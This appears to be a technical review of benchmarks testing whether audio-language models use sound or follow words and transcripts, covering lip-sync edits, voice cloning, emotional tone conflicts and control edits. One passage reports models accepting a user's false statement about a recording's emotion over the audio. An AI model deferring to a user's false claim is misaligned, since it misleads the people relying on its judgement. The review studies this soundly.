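If the speaker is on camera, cutting "do not" from the soundtrack leaves the lips still forming those words, and every later word comes 0.38 seconds before the matching lip movement. Filling the gap with background noise keeps "agree" in sync, but the lips still move silently during the gap. Both methods change the match between lips and sound as well as the words, so a changed answer could be a response to either.

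An editor can deal with this in several ways:

- Use a speaker who is off screen, such as a narrator or someone on the phone. No lips contradict the new words, but this limits the choice of videos, and the picture no longer provides evidence about who is speaking.
- Hide the face, either by choosing footage in which the speaker has turned away or by blurring the mouth in both clips. This loses facial expressions, which might bear on a question about consent.
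- Cut the matching frames as well. At 25 frames per second, that removes nine or ten frames. The lips then fit the remaining words, but the picture jumps. This works only for deletions.
- Regenerate the lips with software that redraws the mouth to fit the new speech. This keeps the speaker visible, but changes the picture as well as the sound.

Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization*, measured how well regenerated lips conceal an edit. They replaced the speech in videos of people talking, sometimes with other speech by the same person, and stretched or compressed the new speech to fit. They left the lips unchanged in half of the edited test videos and regenerated them in the other half with a program called Wav2Lip. Ten people then judged whether each video was real.

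People identified about 87% of the edited videos with the original lips but only 36% of those with regenerated lips, even though the edits changed whole utterances rather than one or two words. They also mistook 8% of the real videos for edited ones. Whether the new speech came from the same person made little difference.

A detector that Zong and colleagues trained on such edits still identified about 94% of the videos with regenerated lips, so the new mouth movements did not match the speech perfectly. It identified 83% when the lips were generated by a different program that was not used in its training. A comprehension test could regenerate the lips in both clips, including the one with its original speech, so that both would at least have the same kind of artificial mouth movements.

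The value of this extra work depends on how many frames the model receives. At one frame per second, a model receives at most one still image of the "do not", which cannot show which words the lips are forming. The model has almost no chance of noticing the mismatch, so leaving the lips unedited may be better because it keeps the picture identical in both clips. A model that samples many frames per second needs one of the other solutions.

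The forensic videos built by Zong and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues could be used to test comprehension, but neither set includes questions about what the speaker said. Testers would have to add questions whose answers depend on the replaced words.

### When speech and a transcript disagree

An audio-language model takes both sound and text, so a tester can give it a recording together with a transcript that does not match it. If the speaker says "I agree" and the transcript reads "I do not agree", the model's answer about whether the speaker consented shows which one it relied on.

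*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) introduces ALME, a benchmark built from such conflicts. It has 57,602 items in eight languages, each with a short recording of natural speech and a transcript in which one number, negation, adjective or time expression has changed. Each question has two possible answers, one that fits the speech and one that fits the transcript. Billa changed the text and left the recordings alone, so the correct answer stays the same and the items are not counterfactual clips in the strict sense. The prompt made clear that the transcript might be wrong and that the model should answer from the audio.

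| Model | Correct from speech alone | Followed the wrong transcript | Same, English | Same, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% | 8.1% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 23.2% | 11.3% | 42.8% |
| Ultravox (8 billion parameters) | 82.2% | 48.8% | 39.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio (7 billion parameters) | 77.9% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 56.2% |

For comparison, Billa replaced the sound with a speech recogniser's transcript, so that two of the models had to choose between two texts with the same warning. Gemini then followed the wrong text only 1.6% of the time and GPT-4o 0.9%. This comparison left out the 6.7% of recordings in which the recogniser got the key word wrong, which are probably the hardest to understand. Leaving them out can't explain the gap between the audio and text results, though. Even if Gemini had followed the wrong text for every one of those recordings when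 given the audio, its rate for the others would still be 10.6%, and GPT-4o's would be 17.7%.

Some of the remaining errors may come from words the models failed to recognise. If GPT-4o's wrong answers from speech alone were coin-flip guesses, it failed to recognise the key word in about 15% of recordings. Falling back on the transcript in those cases could account for well over half of its 23.2%. For Gemini, the same calculation gives about a third.

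The prompt also had a large effect on how often Gemini followed the wrong transcript. In English and Japanese, the rate was 19.0% with the standard warning and 3.8% when the prompt described the transcript as deliberately corrupted. Asking Gemini to transcribe the speech first raised the rate to 33.0%. Billa takes this increase as evidence that the model relies on text when it decides. But the required answer format had no field for a transcription, so Gemini may never have written one, and it may have taken "your transcription" to mean the transcript it was given.

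### Changing the speech as well

In *Who Wins the Conflict?* (June 2026), Cho, Yoo and colleagues synthesised speech for both versions of each ALME sentence. In one pair, "my attorney didn't recommend" becomes "my attorney recommended", which is close to the consent example. Because they had both versions as speech and as text, they could put the changed wording in either the speech or the transcript. They also varied which of the two came first in the prompt. The table shows how often two open models chose the answer that fitted the transcript, averaged over eight languages. All other answers fitted the speech.

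| Wording of the speech | Wording of the transcript | Which came last | Qwen2-Audio | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Changed | Transcript | 71% | 56% |
| Changed | Original | Transcript | 70% | 62% |
| Changed | Original | Speech | 50% | 66% |
| Original | Changed | Speech | 47% | 61% |

When speech and transcript conflicted, Qwen2-Audio followed the transcript 59% of the time on average, and Ultravox 61%. Ultravox followed the transcript more often than the speech in every condition, but Qwen2-Audio clearly did so only when the transcript came last. In English, Qwen2-Audio followed the speech more often when the speech came last. When speech and transcript agreed, both models answered between 86% and 97% of the questions correctly, depending on the language.

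How often the models followed the speech also depended on the kind of word changed. In a related English test, Qwen2-Audio followed the speech for 40% of negations, 44% of numbers, 37% of time expressions and 33% of adjectives. Ultravox followed it less often for negations (22%) and numbers (18%) than for time expressions (36%) and adjectives (37%).

In the prompt they print, Cho and colleagues ask the model to answer "based on the provided inputs", without saying whether to trust the speech or the transcript. Their figures therefore measure the model's preference between the two rather than its errors. If we take the question to be about the speech, the second row of the table is a true counterfactual-clip test, because the speech changes while the transcript stays the same. Qwen2-Audio followed the changed speech 30% of the time, so its pair accuracy cannot be higher than 30%.

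The synthetic voices probably had little influence. When Billa replaced ALME's natural recordings with synthetic speech, the rate at which the four models followed the transcript changed by at most 4.2 percentage points.

Instructions to trust the audio had little effect on Qwen2-Audio. When natural English speech was followed by a changed transcript, the model chose the transcript's answer 69% of the time with Billa's instructions and 72% with Cho and colleagues' neutral prompt. The instructions had a larger effect on Ultravox, which chose the transcript's answer 39% of the time with them and 52% with the neutral prompt. Qwen2-Audio's Arabic results differed much more between the two tests, at 50% in Billa's and 76% in Cho and colleagues'. Billa reports that Qwen2-Audio, unlike the other three models, follows text less in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese than in European languages. That pattern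 may depend on the prompt.

### Models that recognise the words but follow the text

*Beyond Text Following* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 200 English ALME items, first with the speech alone and then with an added text that either agreed with the speech or contradicted it. The table shows how often the models' answers fitted the speech.

| Model | Speech alone | With matching text | With conflicting text |
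|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.5% | 99.5% | 43.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | 92.5% | 93.5% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 96.0% | 97.5% | 37.5% |
| Voxtral-Small | 96.5% | 96.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 99.0% | 99.0% | 25.0% |

Speech recognition errors can explain very little of the models' reliance on text. Qwen3-Omni was right about nearly every recording when given the audio alone, yet it followed the conflicting text in three quarters of cases, the highest share of the five models. Better speech recognition evidently does not guarantee that a model will rely on the speech. Gao and colleagues also examined the models' internals to find the cause and developed a fix.

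These rates may partly reflect the prompt. In the example Gao and colleagues print, which concerns an alarm, the false text is labeled only "Description", with no warning that it could be wrong. A person might reasonably trust such a description over their own ears if the recording were unclear, but the models answered correctly from these recordings when the description was absent.

The text comes after the sound in both Billa's prompts and the example from Gao and colleagues. That order favoured text in Qwen2-Audio. Testing both orders would show whether Qwen3-Omni's 75% is a stable preference for text or partly a preference for whatever comes last. None of the three studies tested a model released in 2026.

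## Synthetic voices: the same words from another speaker or in another tone

A program that transcribes a recording and answers from the text could pass every test in which the edit changes the words. For example, "I agree" and "I do not agree" have different transcripts, so the program can tell them apart without using the sound of the voice. To test whether a model uses the voice, an editor has to keep the words the same and change who says them or how they sound.

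Let T(v) be the transcript of clip v. A model that only transcribes bases its answer on the question and T(v). If T(v₁) = T(v₂), it gives the same answer for both clips, so its pair accuracy is zero, however accurate its transcripts are. Random guessing among five options would get both clips right in 4% of pairs.

Voice cloning, which synthesizes speech in a particular person's voice from a short sample, lets testers use existing recordings to make pairs of clips with the same words in different voices. Without it, they would have to find recordings of different people saying the same sentence, or hire speakers.

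### One sentence in another participant's voice

*HEAR Who Said What* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses voice cloning to test whether models keep track of who said what. In the invented conversation below, which illustrates the edit, only the voice of the first sentence changes.

| Sentence | Voice in the original clip | Voice in the edited clip |
|---|---|---|
| "I brought a cake." | Anna | Ben |
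| "I'll put the kettle on." | Ben | Ben |
| "It has walnuts in it." | Anna | Anna |
| "Can I have a slice?" | Clara | Clara |

The question is "What else did the person who said 'I brought a cake' say?" The correct answer is "It has walnuts in it" for the original clip and "I'll put the kettle on" for the edited clip. A model that ignores voices will probably choose "It has walnuts in it" for both, because whoever brought a cake is likely to know what is in it. It would then be right only about the original clip.

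The edit has four steps:

1. Choose a sentence on which the answer depends.
2. Find three to ten seconds of another participant's speech elsewhere in the same long recording.
3. Give a speech synthesiser the sentence and the sample, so that it produces the sentence in that participant's voice.
4. Put the new speech in place of the old and leave the rest of the clip alone.

Software and human reviewers then check each pair before it enters the benchmark.

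The recordings are real meetings and YouTube videos, cut into clips that last about 93 seconds and have four speakers on average. Some of the 580 pairs are about identity, as in the example, and others are about order (the first thing a certain person said) or quantity (how many people mentioned coffee). Each question has five options. HEAR also has unpaired questions that test voice recognition more directly. In one kind, the model gets a sentence quoted from the clip and has to pick which of five voice samples belongs to the person who said it.

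The people in these recordings did not consent to having their voices cloned. Lee and colleagues therefore release the synthetic audio only for approved, non-commercial research.

### High scores on the originals, much lower scores on the pairs

HEAR's main results give two figures for each kind of paired question, such as "96.2 (47.6)" for Gemini 3.1 Pro on identity. The first is accuracy on the original clips alone, and the bracketed figure is pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model is right on both clips. The 96.2 cannot be accuracy over all clips, because a model that was right on 96.2% of them would get at least 92.4% of the pairs fully right, far more than 47.6%.

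| Model | Matching a quoted sentence to a voice | Identity: originals | Identity: pairs | Order: pairs | Quantity: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 94.1% | 96.2% | 47.6% | 51.3% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 73.9% | 91.9% | 40.5% | 38.3% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4o Audio (preview) | 60.3% | 80.0% | 15.7% | 17.4% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 45.0% | 71.4% | 17.3% | 12.2% | 27.5% |
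| Step-Audio-R1 | 41.0% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 19.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 25.4% | 48.6% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Guessing | 20.0% | 20.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The two Gemini previews are the newest closed models that Lee and colleagues tested.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on the edited identity clips must be between 47.6% and 51.4%. It can't be lower than the pair accuracy, which is 47.6%, and the only other edited clips the model could have got right are in the 3.8% of pairs whose original it got wrong. So the model was right about nearly every original but only about half of the edited clips. It does use voices, since a model that ignored them would pass no pairs, but its 96.2% accuracy on the originals greatly overstates how well it uses them.

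Poor voice recognition probably doesn't explain the gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Answering an identity question from voices alone requires attributing two sentences correctly. If the model did this as reliably as it matches quoted sentences to voice samples, it would be right about 89% of the time (0.941²) with either clip. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives only 36%, so its poor pair accuracy could come largely from difficulty with voices. The words must have helped it reach 80.0% on the originals. Qwen2.5-Omni scores below guessing on all three kinds of pair but well above guessing on the originals, as we'd expect of a model that answers almost entirely from the words.

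The cloned sentences might be harder to attribute than real ones. Lee and colleagues do not report how often people pass the pairs, but reviewers confirmed that each cloned voice sounded like its intended speaker. A training experiment also suggests that the cloned voices are clear enough to attribute. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on about 60,000 questions about conversations, many with cloned sentences from a different synthesiser. Its identity pair accuracy rose from 8.6% to 70.8%, well above Gemini's 47.6%, although it matched fewer quoted sentences to voices than Gemini did (80.1% against 94.1%).

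A model trained on cloned speech might learn to spot clones rather than compare voices. To see how much the edited clips contributed, Lee and colleagues also trained a version without them. Across all 580 pairs, the original model's results work out to 8.6%, while the version trained only on unedited conversations scored 43.0% and the version also trained on edited ones scored 60.0%. Most of the gain therefore came without exposure to cloned sentences. Training did not change the audio encoder, so the encoder's output must already have contained enough information to tell many of the voices apart.

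A small test with human speakers supports the same conclusion. In each synthetic conversation, two speakers state their preferences, and then one of them asks a question such as "What is my favorite city?" The answer depends on who is speaking, so the words of the question are not enough to determine it. Five people re-recorded 50 of these conversations. The trained model scored 96% on the synthetic versions and 98% on the human ones, while the untrained model scored 50% on both, the level expected from guessing. The cloned voices evidently did not cause problems here, though HEAR is harder because it puts one cloned sentence into a long real conversation.

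### The same sentence in another tone

A synthesiser can also keep the speaker and the words the same but change the prosody (pitch, rhythm, loudness and tone). If someone says "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!" in a miserable voice, the right answer to "How does the speaker sound?" is "sad".

*Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of such clips called EMIS. GPT-4.5 wrote 104 sentences. Some name an emotion, like the one about the puppy, some imply one, like "I can't stop smiling after our date last night", and the rest are neutral. Three synthesisers each produced every sentence in four tones (angry, happy, neutral and sad), for a total of 1,248 clips. To set the tone, the researchers gave the synthesiser about 30 seconds of recorded speech from a real speaker expressing that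 emotion.

Models were prompted to ignore the meaning of the words and choose one of the four emotions from tone of voice alone. The table shows how often their answers matched the emotion in the voice and how often they matched the emotion in the words, averaged over the three synthesisers. The last row gives results for a conventional emotion classifier that works from the sound.

| Model | Named emotion: fits voice | Named emotion: fits words | Implied emotion: fits voice | Implied emotion: fits words | Neutral sentence: fits voice | Neutral sentence: answered "neutral" |
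|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 27% | 97% | 33% | 77% | 39% | 82% |
| DeSTA2 | 26% | 96% | 28% | 90% | 34% | 9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 26% | 98% | 30% | 73% | 25% | 9% |
| SALMONN | 28% | 84% | 28% | 25% | 30% | 84% |
| Acoustic classifier | 50% | 30% | 49% | 32% | 49% | 6% |

A model that always follows the words scores exactly 25% on the voice, because one of the four deliveries of each sentence matches its words. Guessing would give about the same score, and Corrêa and colleagues compare the models to a random classifier. The columns for the words show which explanation is right. With one synthesiser, Audio Flamingo 3 followed the words in every clip that named an emotion, so it was right about all the matching deliveries and none of the conflicting ones.

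Corrêa and colleagues also measured how strongly the models' answers were associated with the words and with the voice, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was 0.65 for the words and 0.08 for the voice, so the voice had some influence, but very little.

### How much of the synthetic emotion can people recognise?

Forty people tried to identify the tone in a sample of the clips. They were right 39.4% of the time with the weakest synthesiser, 58.1% and 62.0% with the other two, and 70.8% with real recordings. The synthetic emotion is therefore weaker than the real emotion, and a model that judged tone as well as a person would score about 53% on EMIS. The acoustic classifier came close to this with 50%, but it had the advantage of training on recordings from the same collection as the reference voices.

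The difference between 53% and the models' 26 to 28% on sentences that name an emotion is still large. On the neutral sentences, where the words point to no particular emotion, the models did no better with the synthesisers that people find clearer, which suggests that weak synthesis was not holding them back. The four models averaged 31% with each of the two clearer synthesisers and 35% with the weakest.

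The neutral sentences also test the claim that words override the voice. If a model could identify the tone but relied on the words instead, its score should recover when the words carry no emotion. Audio Flamingo 3's score recovered about half of the distance between 25% and the human score. Qwen2-Audio's score did not recover at all. Qwen2-Audio answered "neutral" only 9% of the time, so it wasn't inferring a neutral mood from the neutral words either. The simplest explanation is that it couldn't identify these tones and relied on the words when they conveyed an emotion. SALMONN's results on implied emotion don't fit the claim either, because its answers matched the words no more often than the voice.

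So EMIS shows clearly that these models follow a named emotion. It gives much weaker evidence that they would have answered correctly without it.

### Models differ in how well they recognise tone

*Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) tested three models on speech in seven styles, including whispering and laughing. Qwen2.5-Omni named the style correctly for 53.7% of the clips, Chroma for 22.6% and Qwen2-Audio for 19.7%, while guessing would score 14.3%. For "Go to hell!", Chroma answered "angry" for every style, and Qwen2-Audio answered "angry" or "disgusted" for six of the seven. Qwen2.5-Omni's answers varied with the style, even for a bland sentence about the weather.

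This makes it hard to defend the general claim that audio-language models ignore tone. However, for some sentences, all three models gave the same answer for every style. These sentences all contained an explicit emotion word, such as "happy" in "Happy reading!" The influence of named emotions seems more general than the inability to recognise tone.

That influence may not come only from the language model. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) reports that mainstream emotion recognisers lose accuracy when tone and words conflict. The systems it compares include speech encoders such as HuBERT and WavLM, which have no language model attached. In most training recordings, words and tone agree, so a recogniser can learn to use either.

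### Neutral, matching, conflicting and wordless speech

LISTEN avoids synthetic voices by using existing recordings of actors, television programmes and spontaneous speech. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, sorted them into four groups:

- Neutral words: actors speak fixed sentences such as "Kids are talking by the door" in different emotions.
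- Matching: the words and the voice express the same emotion.
- Conflicting: sarcastic remarks from television shows.
- Wordless: laughs, sighs and similar sounds.

The models answered multiple-choice questions from the transcript, from the sound, or from both. The table gives their accuracy with sound alone. The number in brackets is the accuracy a model would get if it kept the same mix of answers but assigned them to clips at random. This baseline allows for a model's preference for certain answers. It equals Σ pₖqₖ, where pₖ is how often the model gives answer k and qₖ is how often k is correct.

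| Model | Neutral words | Matching | Conflicting | Wordless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9% (12.8%) | 37.6% (16.9%) | 36.9% (22.5%) | 15.7% (9.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% (10.7%) | 30.7% (12.3%) | 35.8% (15.5%) | 18.0% (12.0%) |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3% (11.3%) | 42.4% (15.8%) | 37.4% (26.7%) | 21.0% (12.6%) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0% (10.9%) | 36.6% (14.1%) | 38.5% (29.5%) | 22.7% (11.4%) |
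| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5% (11.5%) | 36.0% (15.6%) | 36.0% (31.0%) | 22.7% (11.5%) |
| Most common emotion every time | 16.9% | 26.5% | 39.0% | 32.6% |

The recordings with neutral words come closest to minimal pairs, because the sentence stays the same while the emotion changes. Four of the five models scored at least 14 points above their baseline, so they get some information from real voices. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 40% of the angry deliveries and called 43% of them neutral. It was much worse at disgust (6%) and surprise (8%).

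When Chen and colleagues added the transcript, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.8%, and the share of angry deliveries it called neutral rose from 48% to 76%. The emotionless text appears to have made the model more likely to answer "neutral". But Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 34.9% to 41.7% with the same transcripts, so text doesn't always keep a model from using the voice.

Chen and colleagues attribute the frequent "neutral" answers to reliance on words. This is doubtful, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also called most of the wordless clips neutral. For these clips, Chen and colleagues suggest that models fall back on "neutral" when they have no words to rely on. If so, models may answer "neutral" whenever they cannot identify the tone, with or without words, and the neutral answers in the first group are weak evidence that the text influenced the model.

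The sarcastic clips are the only ones in which words and voice conflict, and they are the weakest part of the test. With sound alone, no model beat the 39.0% that comes from always giving the most common answer. With the transcript added, the best score was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 42.6%. When the models received the sound, they labelled many of these clips "ridicule" or "frustration", which the literal meaning of the words would not suggest. These labels don't show that the models stopped relying on the words, because sarcasm is often obvious from the wording, as in "hearing about that never gets old!" The question also changed with the input. Models had to judge the words when they had only the transcript, but the speaker's voice when they had the sound, so either the sound or the different question could have changed their answers.

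Some of the wordless questions are also flawed. In one published example, the clip is a laugh, but the question is about the emotion conveyed by "the literal meaning of this statement". The model answered "happiness", but the answer key had "excitement". Chen and colleagues report no human scores, so we don't know how many such items a person would get right. Some results could instead be too high, because many of the recordings come from well-known collections that the models may have been trained on. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) warns that two other audio-language models had such collections in their training data.

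### Emotion, background sound and speaker traits

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DEAF*, extend the test to other information that a transcript leaves out. Their emotion clips are the EMIS clips, so their emotion results show how more models handle the same material and are not independent confirmation. They made two further sets:

- Background sound: a synthetic voice talks about one place while noise recorded in another plays behind it, for instance a sentence about a kitchen over traffic.
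- Speaker traits: the words suggest a different age or gender from the voice, for example a young man's voice speaking as a retired grandmother.

Xiong and colleagues asked open questions such as "How old does the speaker sound?" Another language model then judged whether each reply fitted the sound, the misleading text or neither. In the first condition, the spoken words conflicted with the sound. In the second, the words and the sound agreed, but the prompt included a false statement such as "The speaker sounds cheerful and upbeat in this recording." The table shows the share of replies that fitted the sound.

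| | Emotion: conflicting words | Background: conflicting words | Speaker: conflicting words | Emotion: false prompt | Background: false prompt | Speaker: false prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 4.3% | 54.7% | 15.9% | 6.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.7% | 4.3% | 37.9% | 1.3% | 10.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 14.6% | 7.9% | 66.4% | 19.2% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
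| Qwen2-Audio | 8.1% | 2.9% | 32.8% | 22.2% | 12.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6.0% | 14.3% | 71.1% | 25.9% | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| SALMONN | 9.8% | 5.3% | 72.8% | 1.5% | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| People | 51.7% | 75.0% | 100.0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Three open models reported the speaker's age or gender from the voice in about two thirds or more of the clips, despite the conflicting words. A model's preference for words can therefore vary. SALMONN was right about 72.8% of speakers but only 9.8% of emotions, which suggests that how much a model relies on the words depends partly on how easily it can identify the cue in the sound.

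The human and model scores are not directly comparable because people chose from a list, while the models answered in their own words. This matters most for background sounds, which include 18 places, some as alike as a kitchen and a laundry room. Qwen3-Omni scored ten points higher when the two places belonged to different categories than when they were similar. For emotion, people scored 51.7%, close to the 53% average in the original EMIS study. Two separate groups of listeners therefore found the synthetic tone unclear in about half of the clips. Unclear tone does not fully explain the models' low scores, since choosing among the four emotions at random would give a score of 25%.

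GPT-4o's 0.9% on speaker traits might reflect a reluctance to judge people's age or gender from their voice. Xiong and colleagues rule out refusals as the main cause only in the emotion test, where 64.7% of GPT-4o's replies followed the words and 34.3% fitted neither answer.

When the prompt stated the wrong emotion, no model was right more than 25.9% of the time, even though the words and the voice both pointed to the right one. The models were evidently following the user's statement. This could be deference, with an assistant accepting what a user says about a recording even if the recording suggests otherwise. When the prompt stated the correct emotion for clips with conflicting words, GPT-4o was right 93.6% of the time, but that score is no better evidence of its hearing than the 1.3% is. When Xiong and colleagues combined a false prompt with conflicting words, every model scored below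 4% on emotion.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that models perceive the acoustic evidence but do not act on it. They base this partly on a sensitivity score, which counts how often the judge's verdict differs between a matching clip and a conflicting one. This score is not evidence that a model perceived the tone. A model that always follows the words gives the same answer to both clips, which is right for the matching clip and wrong for the conflicting one, so its sensitivity would be 100% even if it did not use the voice at all. GPT-4o's sensitivity on emotion was 94.0%, with an accuracy of 0.4%.

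### Which of the two does the question ask about?

A model that follows the words is wrong only if the question is about the voice. A person who says "I'm so happy" in a flat tone may well be happy, so a model asked how the speaker feels could reasonably rely on the words. EMIS instructed models to ignore word meaning, and they still followed emotions named in the speech, so an unclear question can't explain that result. DEAF is nearly as clear. Its question about tone refers to "the speaker's voice", but its question about gender does not mention the voice.

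LISTEN is less clear. Some of its questions that provide both sound and transcript ask for the speaker's "true emotional state" and tell the model to consider both the words and how they are spoken. These questions test whether a model can combine the two, but a wrong answer doesn't show which one the model relied on.

### Everyday mismatches in real recordings

Synthetic clips create extreme conflicts between words and tone, such as delighted words in an angry voice, but the mismatch in real speech is usually milder. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) measured this mismatch in three collections of recordings: scripted sentences read by actors, dialogue from the television series *Friends*, and spontaneous speech in opinion videos.

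The words and the voice of each recording were placed as two points in the same three-dimensional space, whose axes are pleasantness, intensity and sense of control. The position of the words came from a word list, and a speech model estimated the position of the voice. A mismatch score based on the distance between the two points agreed fairly well with human judgements (a rank correlation of 0.65).

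Jing and Laban tested OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 in June 2026, giving it both the sound and the transcript. It did somewhat worse when the mismatch was large. With a prompt that included instructions for resolving conflicts, its accuracy on the scripted sentences was 94.4% for low-mismatch recordings and 85.1% for high-mismatch ones. On *Friends* it was 56.0% and 50.4%. After adjustment for emotion type, recording length and other differences, a one-standard-deviation increase in mismatch multiplied the odds of an error by 1.25 for the scripted sentences, 1.15 for *Friends* and 1.20 for the opinion videos. At the model's usual accuracy, that means about two more errors per hundred recordings for the scripted sentences and between three and five more for the other two collections. Jing and Laban found no reliable effect for Qwen2.5-Omni or GLM-4-Voice on *Friends* or the opinion videos.

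The effect is far smaller than the near-total failure on EMIS, but the tasks differ. Here the correct answer is the speaker's emotion, and the words are legitimate evidence of it. In EMIS, when the words name or imply an emotion, it is the wrong answer in three quarters of the clips.

Even the small effect may not come from a conflict between words and voice. For the opinion videos, mismatch multiplied the odds of an error by 1.22 when the model received only the transcript and by 1.20 when it also received the sound. The voice can't cause errors in a model that never receives it, so these recordings must be harder for some other reason, such as vague or misleading wording. On *Friends*, too, the difference between the two conditions could be due to chance. Only the scripted sentences showed a clear difference, with a multiplier of 0.85 for the transcript alone and 1.25 with the sound.

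These recordings are unedited, so each sentence appears with only one delivery, and they can't be used to test whether another delivery would change the model's answer. Actors could read emotional sentences, such as those in EMIS, in all four tones. This would keep the words fixed, as EMIS does, and listeners would recognise the emotion more often than they do in EMIS.

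## Telling a response to the cue from a response to the edit

Every edit changes more than the cue it is meant to change. A spliced sentence contains a join, a replacement soundtrack has its own background noise, and a cloned voice has the synthesiser's timbre as well as the person's. If a model's answer changes after the edit, the cause may be the cue or one of these side effects.

An edit's side effects can make a model change answers more or less at random, which inflates any score based on how often answers change. Pair accuracy is less affected because the new answer also has to be right. Side effects can also reveal the correct answer. If the obvious answer is wrong in every clip that contains a cloned sentence, a model could pass pairs by detecting the clone and avoiding the obvious answer.

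Research on text shows how large the random part of a response can be. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 written medical cases. The language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases after the swap, and in 14.1% when the researchers instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the 14.9% is not by itself evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

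They then rechecked an earlier study of gender and writing style in medical prompts, comparing each edit with a rewording that changed a similar share of the text. The edit had a larger effect than the rewording in only five of 120 tests, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. The method can still find real effects, since it detected gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from their biographies.

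Rewording works as a control because it keeps the answer the same while changing the text about as much as the edit under test does. A tester can build a similar control for audio by replacing a sound with another recording of the same kind of sound.

### Replacing a bark with another bark

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Changes*, built 600 ten-second soundscapes. Each has a target sound, another sound at a different time and continuous background noise. They asked models which of two sounds was present, the target or one that was not in the clip.

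Suppose the target is a bark and the other option is a doorbell. The test has two main edits:

- Different kind: a doorbell replaces the bark, so the correct answer changes.
- Same kind: another recording of a bark replaces the first one, so the correct answer stays the same.

Both replacements fill the same interval, and the researchers fitted each recording to the gap, set its loudness and blended its edges in the same way. The joins should therefore be about equally noticeable in both versions.

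Each question appears with its options in both orders, which gives 1,200 trials per edit. The table shows how often each model's answer to the edited clip differed from its answer to the original.

| Edit | Correct answer | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Fun-Audio-Chat-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target replaced, different kind | changes | 73.17% | 70.25% | 65.33% |
| Target replaced, same kind | stays | 12.25% | 12.50% | 15.67% |
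| Other sound removed | stays | 5.50% | 7.08% | 7.50% |
| Stretch of background replaced | stays | 1.33% | 1.50% | 1.08% |
| Whole clip silenced | neither option fits | 44.42% | 42.75% | 46.00% |
| Target replaced with itself (sham) | stays | 0.58% | 0.92% | 0.17% |

The gap is the share of answers that change after a different-kind replacement (D) minus the share that change after a same-kind one (S). For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, it is 73.17 − 12.25 = 60.92 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 57 to 65. It is 57.75 points for the smaller Qwen model and 49.67 for Fun-Audio-Chat. Changing the kind of sound evidently changes many more answers than replacing the same stretch of audio with a sound of the same kind.

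The 12.25% reflects differences between recordings as well as the editing, because one bark can be harder to recognise than another. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B went from right to wrong in 7.3% of the same-kind trials and from wrong to right in 5.0%, so its accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 85.9%.

The other controls test narrower explanations. Removing the non-target sound, which Wang and colleagues call the nuisance event, shows whether the model changes its answer whenever any event disappears. Replacing part of the background shows whether it reacts to an edit anywhere in the clip. Both edits had small effects, so the models respond mainly to edits of the target.

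A sham edit puts a recording through the editing process without changing its content. Here the target sound was replaced with itself, and rounding altered about six of the clip's 160,000 samples by the smallest possible step. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B still changed seven of its 1,200 answers, presumably where two answers were almost equally likely. The sham edit shows that the software does no hidden damage to the recording. But putting a sound back exactly where it came from leaves no audible join, so testing the effect of joins still requires the same-kind replacement.

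In a silent clip, neither option is correct. A model that then picked an option at random would change its answer half the time, close to the observed 43 to 46%, while a model that never used the sound would not change its answer.

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's pair accuracy can also be calculated from the published accuracies. It answers correctly on both the original and different-kind clips 72.9% of the time. Its answer changes between those clips 73.17% of the time, so almost every change is from one correct answer to the other. It is correct on all three clips, including the same-kind clip, roughly 66% of the time.

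However, the test offers only two options, so a model that recognises the new sound as "not a bark" will choose the doorbell even if it can't identify a doorbell. A third option, for a sound absent from every version, would test for this.

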